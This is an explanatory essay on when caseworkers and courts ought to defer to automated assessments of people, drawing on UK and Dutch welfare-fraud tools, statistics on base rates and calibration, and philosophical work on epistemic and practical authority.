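# Authority and deference toward automated assessments of people

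## Automated assessments and the two ways of using them

An automated assessment is a score, rank, label, flag or written evaluation of a person that software produces. The software may be as simple as a points formula that fits on a card or as complex as a large language model. Courts, welfare offices, employers, universities and online platforms now use these assessments, and in most of these settings a human decision-maker remains formally responsible for the decision. The decision-maker can use the assessment as an instrument, which means treating it as one piece of evidence to weigh and setting it aside when there are reasons to. The assessment can also serve as a verdict, which settles the decision, by rule or in practice, regardless of what else anyone knows about the person assessed.

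### One flag, used both ways

Simon Pilbrow, a Tesco employee from Staines-upon-Thames, took his wife and two children to Vienna for five days in 2023. In October 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, wrote to tell him that it had no record of his return and had stopped his Child Benefit. It asked for bank statements, school letters and hospital records, according to The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*. Pilbrow pointed out that HMRC's own payroll records would have shown that he lived in the UK.

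The flag on his family came from a data match, which is simpler than a trained model. The Home Office checked benefit claimants against airline passenger data and returned the names of those who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. Both departments knew the data was unreliable in some cases. It records intentions to travel, so a cancelled trip can look like a departure. A family that flies out and comes home by ferry can also appear to have emigrated. The Home Office had advised HMRC that the data alone could not determine residency.

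*HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, documents that HMRC went on to use the flag in both ways. Between August and October 2025 HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended the payments at once. By April 2026 it had found 38% of these claimants ineligible. Another 59% had either proved eligible or dropped out after a payroll check, and the remaining enquiries were still open. Since March 2026 HMRC has responded to much the same flag, with sea and rail data added, by first checking payroll records and then sending a letter. The claimant has at least a month to answer before any payments stop.

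HMRC used the flag as a verdict on whether to stop a payment immediately in 2025, and now uses it as an instrument. Under both procedures, HMRC staff looked at any evidence the family sent before deciding whether it was entitled to the benefit at all. Claimants who never replied lost the benefit under either procedure, so the flag ultimately decided their cases. Some of the 38% may therefore be people who did not reply rather than people who had moved abroad.

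Trained models have been used in the same way. The Dutch tax authorities adopted a "risk classification model" for childcare benefits in 2013. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) describes how the authorities suspended the benefits of parents the model selected and investigated those parents.

### How software produces a score

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look and, unusually, let journalists examine it. The developers started from 3,400 earlier investigations of welfare recipients, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city chose "investigation-worthy" as the outcome to predict and admitted that its staff had applied this label subjectively, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased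 welfare fraud algorithm*.

A fitting procedure then searched for characteristics that correlated with the label. Smart Check used 15, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The resulting model scored each new application, and the city sent every application above 0.56 for further investigation.

Rotterdam's model was larger. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes 315 inputs and 500 decision trees (chains of up to nine questions about a person), with each tree correcting the errors of the ones before. The model gave each person a score between 0 and 1. Rotterdam ranked all recipients by score and referred the top 10% for investigation instead of setting a fixed cut-off, so the number of suspects was set in advance, regardless of how much fraud there was.

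People make choices at each of these steps, and the choice of outcome is probably the least visible. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, gives the example of a company that wants software to find "good" employees. The company could define a good employee as the one who sells the most or the one who is never late. If poorer staff live further out and get stuck in traffic, the second definition puts them at a disadvantage however well they work. Past cases can also introduce bias. In the 1980s, a British medical school built a program from its earlier admission files, and the program reproduced the selectors' bias against women and people with an immigrant background.

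A language model can rate a CV or an interview without any data on past hires, because its developer has trained it on a huge body of general text. The employer writes an instruction (the job, the criteria, perhaps a scale from 1 to 10) and attaches the CV or the interview transcript; the model generates a rating and usually a paragraph of reasons. The wording of the instruction now defines the chosen outcome, and a term like "leadership potential" can mean almost anything. The model also has no fixed list of inputs, so phrasing, layout or a hobby may affect the rating. Running the model again, or slightly rewording the instruction, may change a 7 to a 6. The paragraph of reasons is also generated text and need not describe what produced the rating, although it makes the output look like a colleague's memo. An employer can also train such a model further on its own past hiring decisions,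 but this brings back the medical school's problem.

### What the number means

Scores are calibrated if they match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 30% of people who score 0.3 turn out to have it. Calibration alone does not make a tool useful. If 5% of claimants commit fraud, a tool that gives every claimant a score of 0.05 is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish those who commit fraud from those who don't.

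Rotterdam shows how calibration fails. About half the people in the training data had committed some irregularity, compared with about 21% of a random sample of recipients. A score of 0.6 means odds of 1.5 to 1 in the training data. If the two groups differed only in their rates of irregularity, we could find the odds for real recipients by multiplying by the ratio of the overall odds among recipients (0.21/0.79) to the overall odds in the training data (1). This gives about 0.4 to 1, or a 29% chance. The inflation did not change who came top of Rotterdam's ranking, but it would badly mislead a caseworker who read 0.6 as "probably guilty".

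With a fixed cut-off like Amsterdam's, inflated scores change who is flagged. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers had been flagging around 7% of beneficiaries. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold in the 2023 pilot was too low. Investigations mostly went up, the hit rate barely changed, and the city shelved the project that November.

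Even when calibration is good, equally accurate models can give the same person different scores, a problem called predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example in which two models make identical yes-or-no predictions for everyone, yet one puts a certain person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. The difference wouldn't affect decisions made with a 50% cut-off, but with a 20% cut-off, whether this person faces an investigation depends on which model the office happened to adopt.

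*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) examines equally accurate models that give opposite yes-or-no answers about the same case. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found this in practice, in medical models with statistically indistinguishable performance that gave conflicting predictions for the same patient. Conflicts were more common for some patients than others, and less common among models with more capacity. When such models disagree about someone, their overall accuracy is no reason to prefer one answer, so the verdict depends on arbitrary details of how the model was developed. Agreement is more reassuring, but models trained on the same bad labels can all make the same mistake.

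### Ten thousand claimants

Take 10,000 claimants, of whom 5% are fraudulent. A tool flags 80% of the fraudulent claimants and 10% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Honest | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

Only 400 of the 1,350 flags, about 30%, are correct. The tool flags four fifths of fraudulent people and only a tenth of honest ones, but there are 19 honest people for every fraudulent one, so most of the people it flags are honest.

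The tool still finds fraud much more often than random checks would. An office that checked 1,350 people at random would expect to find about 68 frauds, while the flagged list holds 400. A human screener would not necessarily do better, since a caseworker with the same two rates would produce the same table. But a flag is a poor substitute for a finding of fraud, because most of the flagged people here are honest. An office that stopped payment on every flag would cut off 950 honest people along with 400 dishonest ones.

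How much a low hit rate matters depends on what happens to the people flagged. A 30% hit rate may be enough to justify a phone call. HMRC had a much better rate in its 2024 pilot, where 61% of enquiries ended in a finding of ineligibility, and it took this as support for suspending payments immediately. But about four in ten of the households it suspended were entitled to the money.

The 30% is also an average for flagged people about whom the office knows nothing else, and the office can usually find out more. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a payroll check clears 60% of the honest people on the list and wrongly clears 5% of the fraudulent ones. That leaves 380 of the 950 honest people and 380 of the 400 fraudulent ones. The hit rate rises from 30% to 50%, and the office has cleared 570 honest people without contacting them. An office can make this improvement if it uses the flag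 as an instrument, but not if it acts on the flag alone.

The 30% figure also does not carry over from one office to another, because it depends on the base rate. Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates that opposed Smart Check, put fraudulent applications at around 3%. At that rate, about 20% of the same tool's flags would be correct, compared with about 68% at Rotterdam's rate of 21%. The two rates measure different things (fraudulent applications in Amsterdam, any irregularity among recipients in Rotterdam), but the gap gives an idea of how little a decision-maker can learn from "80% detection" without knowing the base rate.

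### Between ignoring an output and obeying it

Cases in which an output conflicts with the rest of the file show how an office actually uses it. If the decision-maker does what she would have done without the output, she is ignoring it. If the output changes her decision in some of these cases but not others, she is treating it as one input among several.

A stronger arrangement makes the output a default, which stands unless the decision-maker gives reasons for departing from it. Such a departure is called an override. The effect of a default depends a lot on how much work an override takes, which can range from ticking a box to writing a justification for a supervisor at the end of a long day. The strongest arrangement is a binding rule, under which nobody may depart from the output.

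A single tool can have more authority over one decision than over another. Rotterdam's ranking came close to a binding rule on who faced an investigation, but it did not by itself decide who lost benefits. Amsterdam's flag was weaker. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the algorithm "only advises": one employee checked whether the case merited investigation, another investigated, and a third, from a different department, made the decision. Staff could also send on an application that the tool had not flagged.

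Practice can drift away from that formal rule. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had used no automated decision-making in 2025, because staff suspended the payments manually, following guidance. But the pilot had included a payroll check before any enquiry, and this was the main thing that could have contradicted the flag. For the rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. A person adds little to a decision when they have little evidence to weigh against the flag. When HMRC ran a simplified payroll check after the outcry, it reinstated 5,327 payments, 22% of all cases.

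Missing information is one cause of such drift. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites a warning by Wagner and colleagues that people rubber-stamp prepared decisions because they lack the time, context or skills to do otherwise, and adds that people may follow the computer to minimise their own responsibility. Another cause is automation bias, which means following an automated output, or failing to check it, despite available signs that it is wrong. Amsterdam wrote work instructions and trained its staff to counter this bias. The register entry is good evidence of the city's intentions, but only weak evidence of how its caseworkers behaved.

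Counting how often staff agree with a tool will not reveal the drift on its own either. If staff accept 95% of flags, the flags may be excellent or nobody may be reading the files, and telling which requires knowing how often the flags are right. In the 10,000-person example, an office that confirmed 95% of the flags as fraud would be wrong about at least 880 people. Whether staff review the flags in practice or only formally also matters in law, because data protection law has special rules for solely automated decisions, which are those without meaningful human involvement.

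### Deference and two kinds of authority

Deference means adopting another's conclusion because of its source, without judging the reasons for it oneself. A caseworker defers to a tool when she passes a case on because the tool flagged it. She is not deferring if the tool highlights three addresses on an applicant's file and she becomes suspicious after thinking them over.

Deference is often sensible. Most patients take a pharmacist's word on whether two drugs interact, and they would be foolish to work it out themselves. The pharmacist is an epistemic authority for them, meaning a source so much better placed to answer a question that others have reason to believe the answer. Philosophers disagree about whether an authority's judgment should replace one's own reasons (preemption) or be weighed heavily alongside them (the total evidence view).

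Practical authority is the standing to give directives that others have a duty to follow. A football referee has it, so a penalty stands even when everyone in the ground can see it was a mistake. In Pilbrow's case, he had one kind of authority and HMRC had the other. He was far better placed than HMRC to know where he lived, but HMRC was entitled to demand papers and stop the money.

An automated assessment can have epistemic authority without practical authority, or the reverse. A well-tested score may be the best evidence available on a question even though nobody has a duty to act on it. An office can also order its staff to follow a score that they have little reason to believe. Epistemic authority also varies with the question. A tool might rank 10,000 files better than any caseworker but be no help in establishing whether someone took a ferry, because none of its inputs record that.

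Statistical comparisons can show whether an output is more accurate than the people it would guide or replace, and laboratory and field studies can show how those people respond to it. Official inquiries and research with the people assessed can show what harm a wrong or unexplained output does and how an office came to treat it as final. Philosophical argument addresses when deference is justified and what the person assessed is owed, while the law determines what an office may do in the meantime.

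## Philosophical arguments about when a machine's output deserves deference

Much of the debate about deferring to AI systems goes back to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who was writing about governments. Raz asked how it could be reasonable to do something because somebody else says so, when you could think the matter through yourself. The anarchist philosopher Robert Paul Wolff held that it never is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) describes his view, a rational person must always act on her own assessment of right and wrong, and anyone who obeys an order regardless of its merits fails in that duty.

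### Raz's service conception

Raz replied that an authority can help people do what they already have reason to do. He called this the service conception of authority. Its core is the normal justification thesis, which holds that someone has authority over you if you would probably comply better with the reasons that apply to you by treating their directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. For example, taxpayers already have reason to pay a fair share towards common goods, and a tax authority can work out what share is fair when they can't each do so themselves.

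Two further claims go with this. According to the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on the reasons that already apply to the people it directs. Under the preemption thesis, a directive then replaces those reasons, so you don't weigh it alongside them.

Raz analyses preemption as a reason to do what the directive requires, together with an "exclusionary reason", which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. The exclusion can be narrow. A manager's instruction may exclude an employee's view that some other task would be more efficient, but it need not exclude the fact that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral. Critics ask how people could know when to make an exception without the deliberation that the directive was meant to spare them. Raz answers that they should make exceptions only in clear cases, which they can recognise without reopening every decision.

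Raz also thought that a government has authority only over the people, and on the subjects, for which following its directives improves matters. In some areas of life, it is more important to decide for yourself than to decide well, a limit he called the independence thesis. For example, someone should choose his own friends even if a team of government psychologists might choose better ones for him.

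Another possible condition is that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate before they are justified in following it. Placani, in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, takes Raz to require this and criticises his theory on that basis. Kirby, in *The Service Conception*, finds it hard to establish whether Raz assumes such a requirement. The requirement seems sensible for automated assessments whatever Raz intended, because a caseworker who has never seen an error rate for her office's fraud tool can't tell whether following it makes her decisions better or worse.

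### Whose authority stands behind a score

The central idea of the service conception applies easily to software. If a caseworker makes fewer mistakes by following a score than by relying on her own reading of the files, she gets that benefit whether a machine or a person produced the score.

Directives are a harder case because, on Raz's view, a directive must represent somebody's judgment about the relevant reasons, though that somebody can be a collective body, as the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2013) explains. When HMRC stopped Simon Pilbrow's Child Benefit, probably nobody had judged that he had emigrated. The Home Office had supplied a data match and advised that such data could not determine residency. HMRC had judged that stopping payments to flagged families in general was worth doing. The practical authority behind the suspension therefore came from HMRC's guidance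 to its staff, and the flag only identified the families to whom staff applied it.

Making a tool better would not give it authority over the person using it. The philosopher Stephen Darwall gives the example of a financial adviser whose client would make more money by following her instructions. The client may be foolish to ignore her, but he isn't accountable to her for doing so, and she has no standing to demand that he comply. Darwall meant this as an objection to Raz, since the adviser seems to pass the test of the normal justification thesis. Raz could reply that her recommendations are conditional and matter only to people who want financial gains. Either way, a score has no more authority than the adviser. A caseworker who disregards a good fraud score may be doing her job badly, but she is accountable to her manager for that.

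The political philosopher Nathan Adams adds to Raz's account of authority that an authority needs to be trustworthy and to recognise the responsibility that comes with changing what other people have reason to do. On that view, managers who order staff to follow a tool and then blame the tool for the results undermine their standing to give the order.

None of this yet gives anyone authority over the person assessed. A fraud flag may help a caseworker act on her reasons, but it doesn't help the claimant act on his. Some critics of Raz hold that political authority depends on a special bond between rulers and the people they rule, and in *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considers whether consent or membership of a community could create one. Other philosophers base a state's authority on the urgent purposes it serves, such as maintaining a minimally just system of cooperation, and these purposes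 could plausibly include checking benefit claims. Both approaches concern the state's relationship with the claimant, so a tool's accuracy isn't enough to establish authority over him.

### From orders to beliefs

A source can give you a reason to believe something without having any right to give you orders, so software fits more naturally into theories of authority over belief than theories of authority over action. Linda Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority* (2012) extends Raz's preemption thesis from action to belief. According to Zagzebski, someone who realises that an epistemic authority believes a claim should adopt the belief and replace all their earlier reasons on the matter with the fact that the authority believes it. In *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, McMyler (2014) treats this parallel between belief and action as central to Zagzebski's book. Christoph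 Jäger calls the approach "Hobbesian" in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) and argues that it has problematic results.

The main support for preemption is the track-record argument, which both Raz and Zagzebski use. Suppose a source is right more often than you are on some kind of question, and you weigh its answer against your own reasons. If your reasons never change the final answer, weighing them was a waste of time. If they sometimes do, you are replacing the source's answer with your own less reliable one, and over many cases you should expect to be wrong more often than if you had followed the source.

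The argument for preemption has a gap because it assumes that you do no better than usual when you depart from the source. If you can tell which cases the source is likely to get wrong, you can do better than it by departing only in those cases, even if it is more accurate than you overall. Most of the dispute over preemption concerns how often people can do this.

### Whether software can be an epistemic authority

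Zagzebski's thesis concerns an authority's beliefs, which is a problem for applying it to a points formula, since a formula has none. Rico Hauswald, who introduced the idea of "artificial epistemic authorities", avoids the problem by defining authority by its function. According to *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025), he holds that an epistemic authority must be in a better position than others to provide reliable knowledge. Lange agrees that some AI systems could qualify. The idea that they already serve as authorities is so intuitive to him that he counts it as evidence against any definition that requires beliefs.

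Lange uses Jäger's definition, which makes authority relative to a person, a subject and a time. A source is an authority for someone if it is in a substantially better position than she is, can help her find what she wants to know, and she correctly recognises this. The same fraud tool could therefore be an authority for a caseworker in her first week but not for a colleague with twenty years' experience.

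Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replies to Hauswald that large language models can't be epistemic authorities if they can't take responsibility or be held accountable. Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that high predictive accuracy does not give an AI system genuine expertise. They allow it only weak authority in certain contexts, according to the summary in *New Publication*, an announcement from IBME, a biomedical ethics institute in Zurich.

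This disagreement matters less than it seems for a caseworker deciding what to believe, since people believe thermometers without holding them accountable. But accountability does matter when an output turns out to be wrong, because someone has to notice, correct the record and perhaps pay compensation. Mizrahi's condition seems misplaced as a test of whether to believe a score, but it is a good reason to want a named person responsible for any decision that relies on one.

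### Lange's case against AI preemptionism

Lange uses the term "AI preemptionism" for the view that the output of a recognised artificial epistemic authority should replace the user's own reasons for or against a conclusion. He grants that the view has a special appeal, because some systems in narrow domains make fewer errors than human experts, don't get tired and have no career interests. He still rejects it, because he thinks three familiar objections to preemption become more serious when the authority is a machine.

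One objection to preemption is that it encourages uncritical deference. Even a good authority may have missed something a layperson knows, and the layperson loses that knowledge if she discards her own reasons. Lange worries that users of an opaque system with impressive statistics will assume it has already taken their reasons into account. A caseworker might know that a claimant has had three addresses in a year because of a house fire. If the tool's only input is the number of addresses, it can't have allowed for the fire, but she couldn't tell that from the score alone. A preemptionist could fairly answer that this is an objection to how people use tools, which an office could address by telling its staff what the inputs are. The worry still has some force, since laboratory experiments have measured automation bias.

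Lange's next objection is entrenchment, which the philosopher Jennifer Lackey raised against preemption in general. People who grow up trusting a bad authority will find it hard to escape if they replace their own reasons with its views. Lange argues that AI systems make this worse because they can shape what their users see and because they lack the usual signs of failure, such as hesitation or faulty reasoning. A similar problem arises when a welfare office investigates only the people its model flags and trains the next model on the results, because the office will never learn about fraud among the people the model overlooks. But Lange's claim about signs of failure is too broad. A language model often writes caveats and reasons, although these may not reflect how it produced its rating. An office can also test a tool for errors on thousands of old cases, which would be much harder with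 a caseworker.

The remaining objection is that preemption cuts people off from the grounds of their beliefs. When a doctor defers to a senior colleague, she can usually reconstruct some of the colleague's reasoning because they share a training. Lange argues that when she defers to an opaque diagnostic system, she gives up her own grounds and gets no others in return. This seems to be his strongest point about assessments of people. A caseworker who defers to such a system may well hold a true belief about a claimant, but if he asks why she stopped his payments, she can tell him only that the score was high.

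### Lange's alternative and its four conditions

Lange's own proposal is a total evidence view. The user treats the output as a contributory reason, to be combined with her other reasons. In practice she should withhold or revisit her deference in any of four situations:

- the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system;
- evidence suggests that the system has a systematic bias or keeps making errors;
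- a comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees;
- she has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, she defers. Lange claims three advantages for this approach. Experts who have to look out for these situations are less likely to lose their skills. The approach also gives a reason for human oversight based on accuracy rather than moral or political values. Finally, it explains why distrust of an unproven system can be rational.

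HMRC's flags in 2025 met at least three of the conditions for withholding deference. HMRC used travel data to judge residency even though the Home Office had advised against it, both departments knew about recurring errors, and the data match left out relevant evidence in HMRC's own payroll records.

Predictive multiplicity makes the condition about disagreement harder to apply, because it may be possible to build a comparably reliable model that disagrees about a given person. It would be odd if a caseworker had to withhold deference when her office had such a model but could defer when it had never looked for one. A sensible reading would require offices to look, at least before high-stakes decisions, and to treat a case as open when the models conflict.

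Lange accepts that his standards are demanding and that few current systems will easily meet them. He thinks narrowly focused medical imaging tools come close when they have gone through rigorous clinical validation and let clinicians question odd results. Most tools that assess people would have trouble meeting the same standard. Amsterdam's Smart Check was trained on a label that city staff had applied subjectively, so even a well-run validation would mostly have shown how closely the model matched their past judgments.

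Lange's proposal also looks a lot like preemption with a list of exceptions. He defines the total evidence view as combining the output with one's own reasons, but in an ordinary case, where none of the four conditions holds, his user simply defers.

### The defence of preemption

Defenders of preemption have moved towards the same position. Arnon Keren bases his defence on an account of trust. On his account, trusting someone partly means having a reason not to take precautions against being let down, and a person who insists on weighing all the evidence herself is taking precautions.

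Constantin and Grundmann give the most careful defence in *Epistemic Authority*, using the idea of an undercutting defeater. Suppose a wall looks red to you, and then you learn that a red light is shining on it. You have no new evidence that the wall is some other colour, but its looking red no longer supports the belief that it is red. Constantin and Grundmann argue that learning an authority's view affects a layperson's evidence in a similar way. It gives her a good reason to adopt the view, and typically also a reason to think that the authority has better evaluated the same evidence she holds. If so, she should stop relying on that evidence directly, because she would be counting it twice.

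Grundmann argues in *Preemptive Authority* that a layperson can reject some outrageous expert judgments, but never merely because they are outrageous, since some outrageous claims are true. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel defends the narrower thesis that people may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases.

When the assessor is software, people can often check the assumption Constantin and Grundmann rely on. It can be unclear whether a human expert has considered your evidence, but a model like Smart Check has a fixed list of 15 inputs. If a caseworker's suspicion rests entirely on things in that list, and testing shows that the model uses them better than she does, the case for setting her view aside is strong. If it rests on what the applicant told her at an interview, the model has not evaluated that evidence, so the argument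 doesn't apply. With a language model that reads the entire file, the argument would cover much more of what she knows. There would still have to be evidence that the model's evaluation was better than hers, and the model would have no access to a conversation that nobody wrote down.

A second opinion can add information even when it is based on the same evidence. Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 80% of cases and a caseworker in 70%, and their errors are independent. They agree in 62% of cases, and when they agree they are right about 90% of the time. When they disagree, the tool is right about 63% of the time. The caseworker should side with the tool either way, so preemption and total evidence recommend the same answer, but they differ on how confident she should be. Strict preemption sets her confidence at 80% whether or not she and the tool agree. This discards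 information that would matter if 63% confidence were enough to justify a phone call but not stopping someone's benefit.

The calculation depends on the caseworker's opinion being at least partly independent of the tool's output. If the opinion were only a noisier version of that output, it would add nothing, and the preemptionists would be right to ignore it. In *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz take the formal approach much further and argue that preemption is false given reasonable assumptions about reliability.

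### What departures cost

The practical dispute is about when a caseworker should decide for herself. A tool might be right 80% of the time and a caseworker 70%, but in 10% of cases she might also have a decisive extra fact that makes her right 95% of the time. The psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example is a man's broken leg, which overturns a well-founded prediction that he will go to the cinema.

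If she sets the tool aside only when she has such a fact, her decisions are right in 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 95% = 81.5% of cases, 1.5 percentage points more than the tool alone. Each further case she decides herself replaces an 80% chance of being right with a 70% chance. The gain is gone once she does this in 15% of all cases, or one in six of those where she has no decisive fact, and beyond that she does worse than the tool alone.

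| Cases the caseworker decides for herself | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Only those with a decisive fact (10% of all cases) | 81.5% |
| Those, plus 15% of all cases without one | 80.0% |
| Those, plus 30% of all cases without one | 78.5% |
| All of them | 72.5% |

She will agree with the tool in many of the cases she decides for herself, and nobody would record those as overrides. If their errors are independent and the question is yes-or-no, the 15% contains only about 6 overrides per 100 cases. An office could therefore lose the whole benefit of its caseworkers' extra knowledge at an override rate that looked quite low.

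These figures assume that the tool is right 80% of the time in every group of cases, and that the caseworker is right 70% of the time whenever she decides without a decisive fact. The first assumption is probably unfair to her. A fact is often decisive because the tool lacked it and got the case wrong. If the tool was right in only 50% of the cases where she has such a fact, and still 80% overall, setting it aside there would raise accuracy to 84.5%, and she could decide for herself without such a fact in about 34% of all cases before the advantage disappeared. The second assumption could be wrong in either direction. Her hunches may come mostly in cases where the tool is weak, or they may come from irritation with rude claimants.

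The numbers support a rule that both sides could largely accept, which is to follow a well-tested tool unless you can name a fact that it did not have and that clearly bears on the answer. This rule is close to Raz's clear cases and to Lange's last condition. It also fits Constantin and Grundmann's view, because the tool can't have evaluated a fact it never had. Caseworkers would need to distinguish decisive facts from facts that merely feel decisive, and experiments have to test whether they can. The rule also assumes that the tool is more accurate than the caseworkers.

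Counting correct decisions also treats all errors as equal. Wrongly stopping an honest family's benefit may be far worse than missing a small fraud. An office that thinks so might want its staff to depart from the tool more readily when they doubt that a payment should stop than when they doubt that it should continue. The tool could not calculate from its data how much worse one error is than the other.

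### Questions without a fact to track

The track-record argument supports deference only to a source that outperforms the person who defers to it. Developers and sceptics can check how well a tool predicts missed court dates by comparing thousands of its predictions with what happened, at least for defendants who were released. They can't check in this way whether a defendant deserved mercy, or which of two applicants was the worthier person, because no later event shows the right answer. The only data on such questions are the decisions that people have already made. For a model trained on past sentences, "90% accurate" would mean that it agreed with past judges 90% of the time, which can't show that it outperforms judges.

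Many official decisions contain both kinds of question. Before detaining a defendant, a court must estimate how likely he is to miss his hearing and decide how high a risk justifies jailing someone who has not been convicted. A judge who deferred entirely to a tool on the risk would still have to decide the threshold. Amsterdam's cut-off of 0.56 likewise reflected people's judgment about how many investigations of innocent applicants were acceptable, although it looked like a technical setting.

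One reply is that moral questions can have experts too. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that someone who understands moral arguments and has time to gather the facts should reach sound conclusions more often than someone who doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some legal philosophers go further and treat political authorities as sources of knowledge about people's duties. Most of us also know someone whose advice on a hard decision we would prefer to our own first thoughts. If people can be better or worse at these questions, it is not obvious why only a human could be good at them.

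Moral judgment can also be tested to some extent without outcomes to check it against. A developer can see whether a system treats similar cases alike, whether changing only the defendant's name changes its answer, and whether it agrees with what experienced people conclude after a long discussion with all the facts available. Software might well do better on these tests than an official who has many cases to decide and little time.

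The reply shows that expertise about moral questions is possible, but not that a score deserves deference. A system can be perfectly consistent and still be too harsh every time. If the test is agreement with a panel of thoughtful people, the panel is the authority and the system estimates its view. That estimate could be useful, because a judge who learns that her proposed sentence is much longer than such a panel would give has a good reason to think again. But thoughtful panels disagree about punishment in a way that they don't disagree about whether someone turned up in court, so she would need her own view about which panel to trust. The requirement that Placani finds in Raz, that people be able to know an authority is legitimate, is very hard to meet here.

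Raz's independence thesis raises a further doubt, since it holds that deciding for oneself can be more important than deciding well. His cases concern choices about one's own life, such as choosing friends, whereas a judge sentencing a stranger is deciding about someone else's. Extending the thesis to mercy therefore takes an additional argument. The most promising one is that mercy is an act, so a correct belief can't replace it. If you owe a friend £500, an accurate prediction that she would forgive the debt doesn't cancel it, because she has to forgive it herself. A court's mercy seems similar, in that someone with the power to punish has to decide not to use all of it.

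A legislature could still write a rule that shortens the sentence of anyone whose score passes some threshold. The legislators would have made the choice for a whole class of people without knowing any of them. Whether the person assessed can insist that somebody make that choice in his own case is a separate question. The legal scholar Aziz Huq is sceptical of any general right to a human decision.

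## Philosophical arguments about what the person assessed is owed

People who object to an automated assessment often object to more than its mistakes. A claimant might accept that a fraud score was accurate and still complain that nobody looked at her case, gave her a reason or let her reply. Philosophers and legal scholars have developed such complaints into claims that the office using the score should treat her as an individual, give her reasons, hear her side, believe her about her own life, and have somebody answer for the judgement. If any of these claims holds regardless of accuracy, an office can wrong someone even when the score is correct.

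### Treating people as individuals

Many scores rely on statistical discrimination, which uses easily obtained information as a stand-in for the trait that matters. An airline might use a pilot's age, for example, instead of testing whether he can still fly safely. Orwat (2024), in *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity*, objects that nobody then examines the person's own traits and circumstances. The person bears the consequences of facts about a group, often drawn entirely from data on other people. Orwat connects this to German constitutional law, under which the state may not treat a human being as a mere object.

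The philosopher Christine Susienka (2026) writes in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, an article in the journal Philosophy of AI, that people deserve a judgement about their own case and that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". The claim about probability is too strong. If 30% of claimants with a certain pattern are ineligible, compared with 5% of all claimants, the pattern is a good reason to check a claimant who fits it.

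The usual reply is that human judgement also generalises from past cases. A manager who doubts an applicant because she has had four jobs in five years is relying on how earlier job-changers turned out, and he may have known only a handful of them. Meeting her doesn't avoid the problem, because a hesitant answer is evidence only if hesitation has been linked to something in other people. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, adds that designers can give software details about the individual, while a human official may have only statistics.

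Part of the claim holds despite this reply. A person can reasonably expect a decision-maker to consider relevant, easily obtained facts about her, such as the house fire that explains her three addresses in a year. A caseworker who never opens the file fails her in the same way as a tool that counts only addresses. The effort the office owes her plausibly depends on what she stands to lose.

The claim is also stronger when the decision assigns blame for something in the past. Huq explains why with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time, so its owner can sensibly bet from another room that the screen is blue. A friend who walks past and sees a blue screen has a different kind of evidence, because she would have noticed if it had been another colour. A fraud score is often like the owner's bet. If it depends only on characteristics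 that a claimant shares with people who cheated, it would be just as high if he had been honest. That may be good enough for choosing whom to check, but it is a poor basis for fines, partly because a fine that people can't avoid by behaving honestly doesn't deter anyone.

Huq accepts the point about deterrence but replies that deterrence is the state's interest, so its loss gives the individual no complaint. This reply seems too quick, because an honest claimant who is fined because of what similar people did has a complaint of his own, whether or not the fine deters others.

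### Giving reasons

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) argues that people are owed reasons because reasons enable "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to adjust one's behaviour to their rules. On her general account, a right protects a weighty and widespread interest from a standing threat by limiting what decision-makers may do, provided the burden is tolerable.

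This ability matters especially in hierarchical institutions that people have not chosen to join, such as welfare systems. Opacity threatens it because a claimant who doesn't know which rule counted against her can't dispute the rule or comply with it next time. Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to causal and normative explanations based on rules. A causal explanation might be that the claimant's three addresses raised her score, and a normative explanation might be the office's reasons for thinking it fair to count addresses.

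In *No right to an explanation*, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to an explanation. MINT Lab, a research group, describes them in its notice about the article, *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, as finding a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Cases that fit are easy to imagine. A family whose benefit stopped by mistake mainly needs the money back, and a model with 500 decision trees may not have an explanation that is both short and true.

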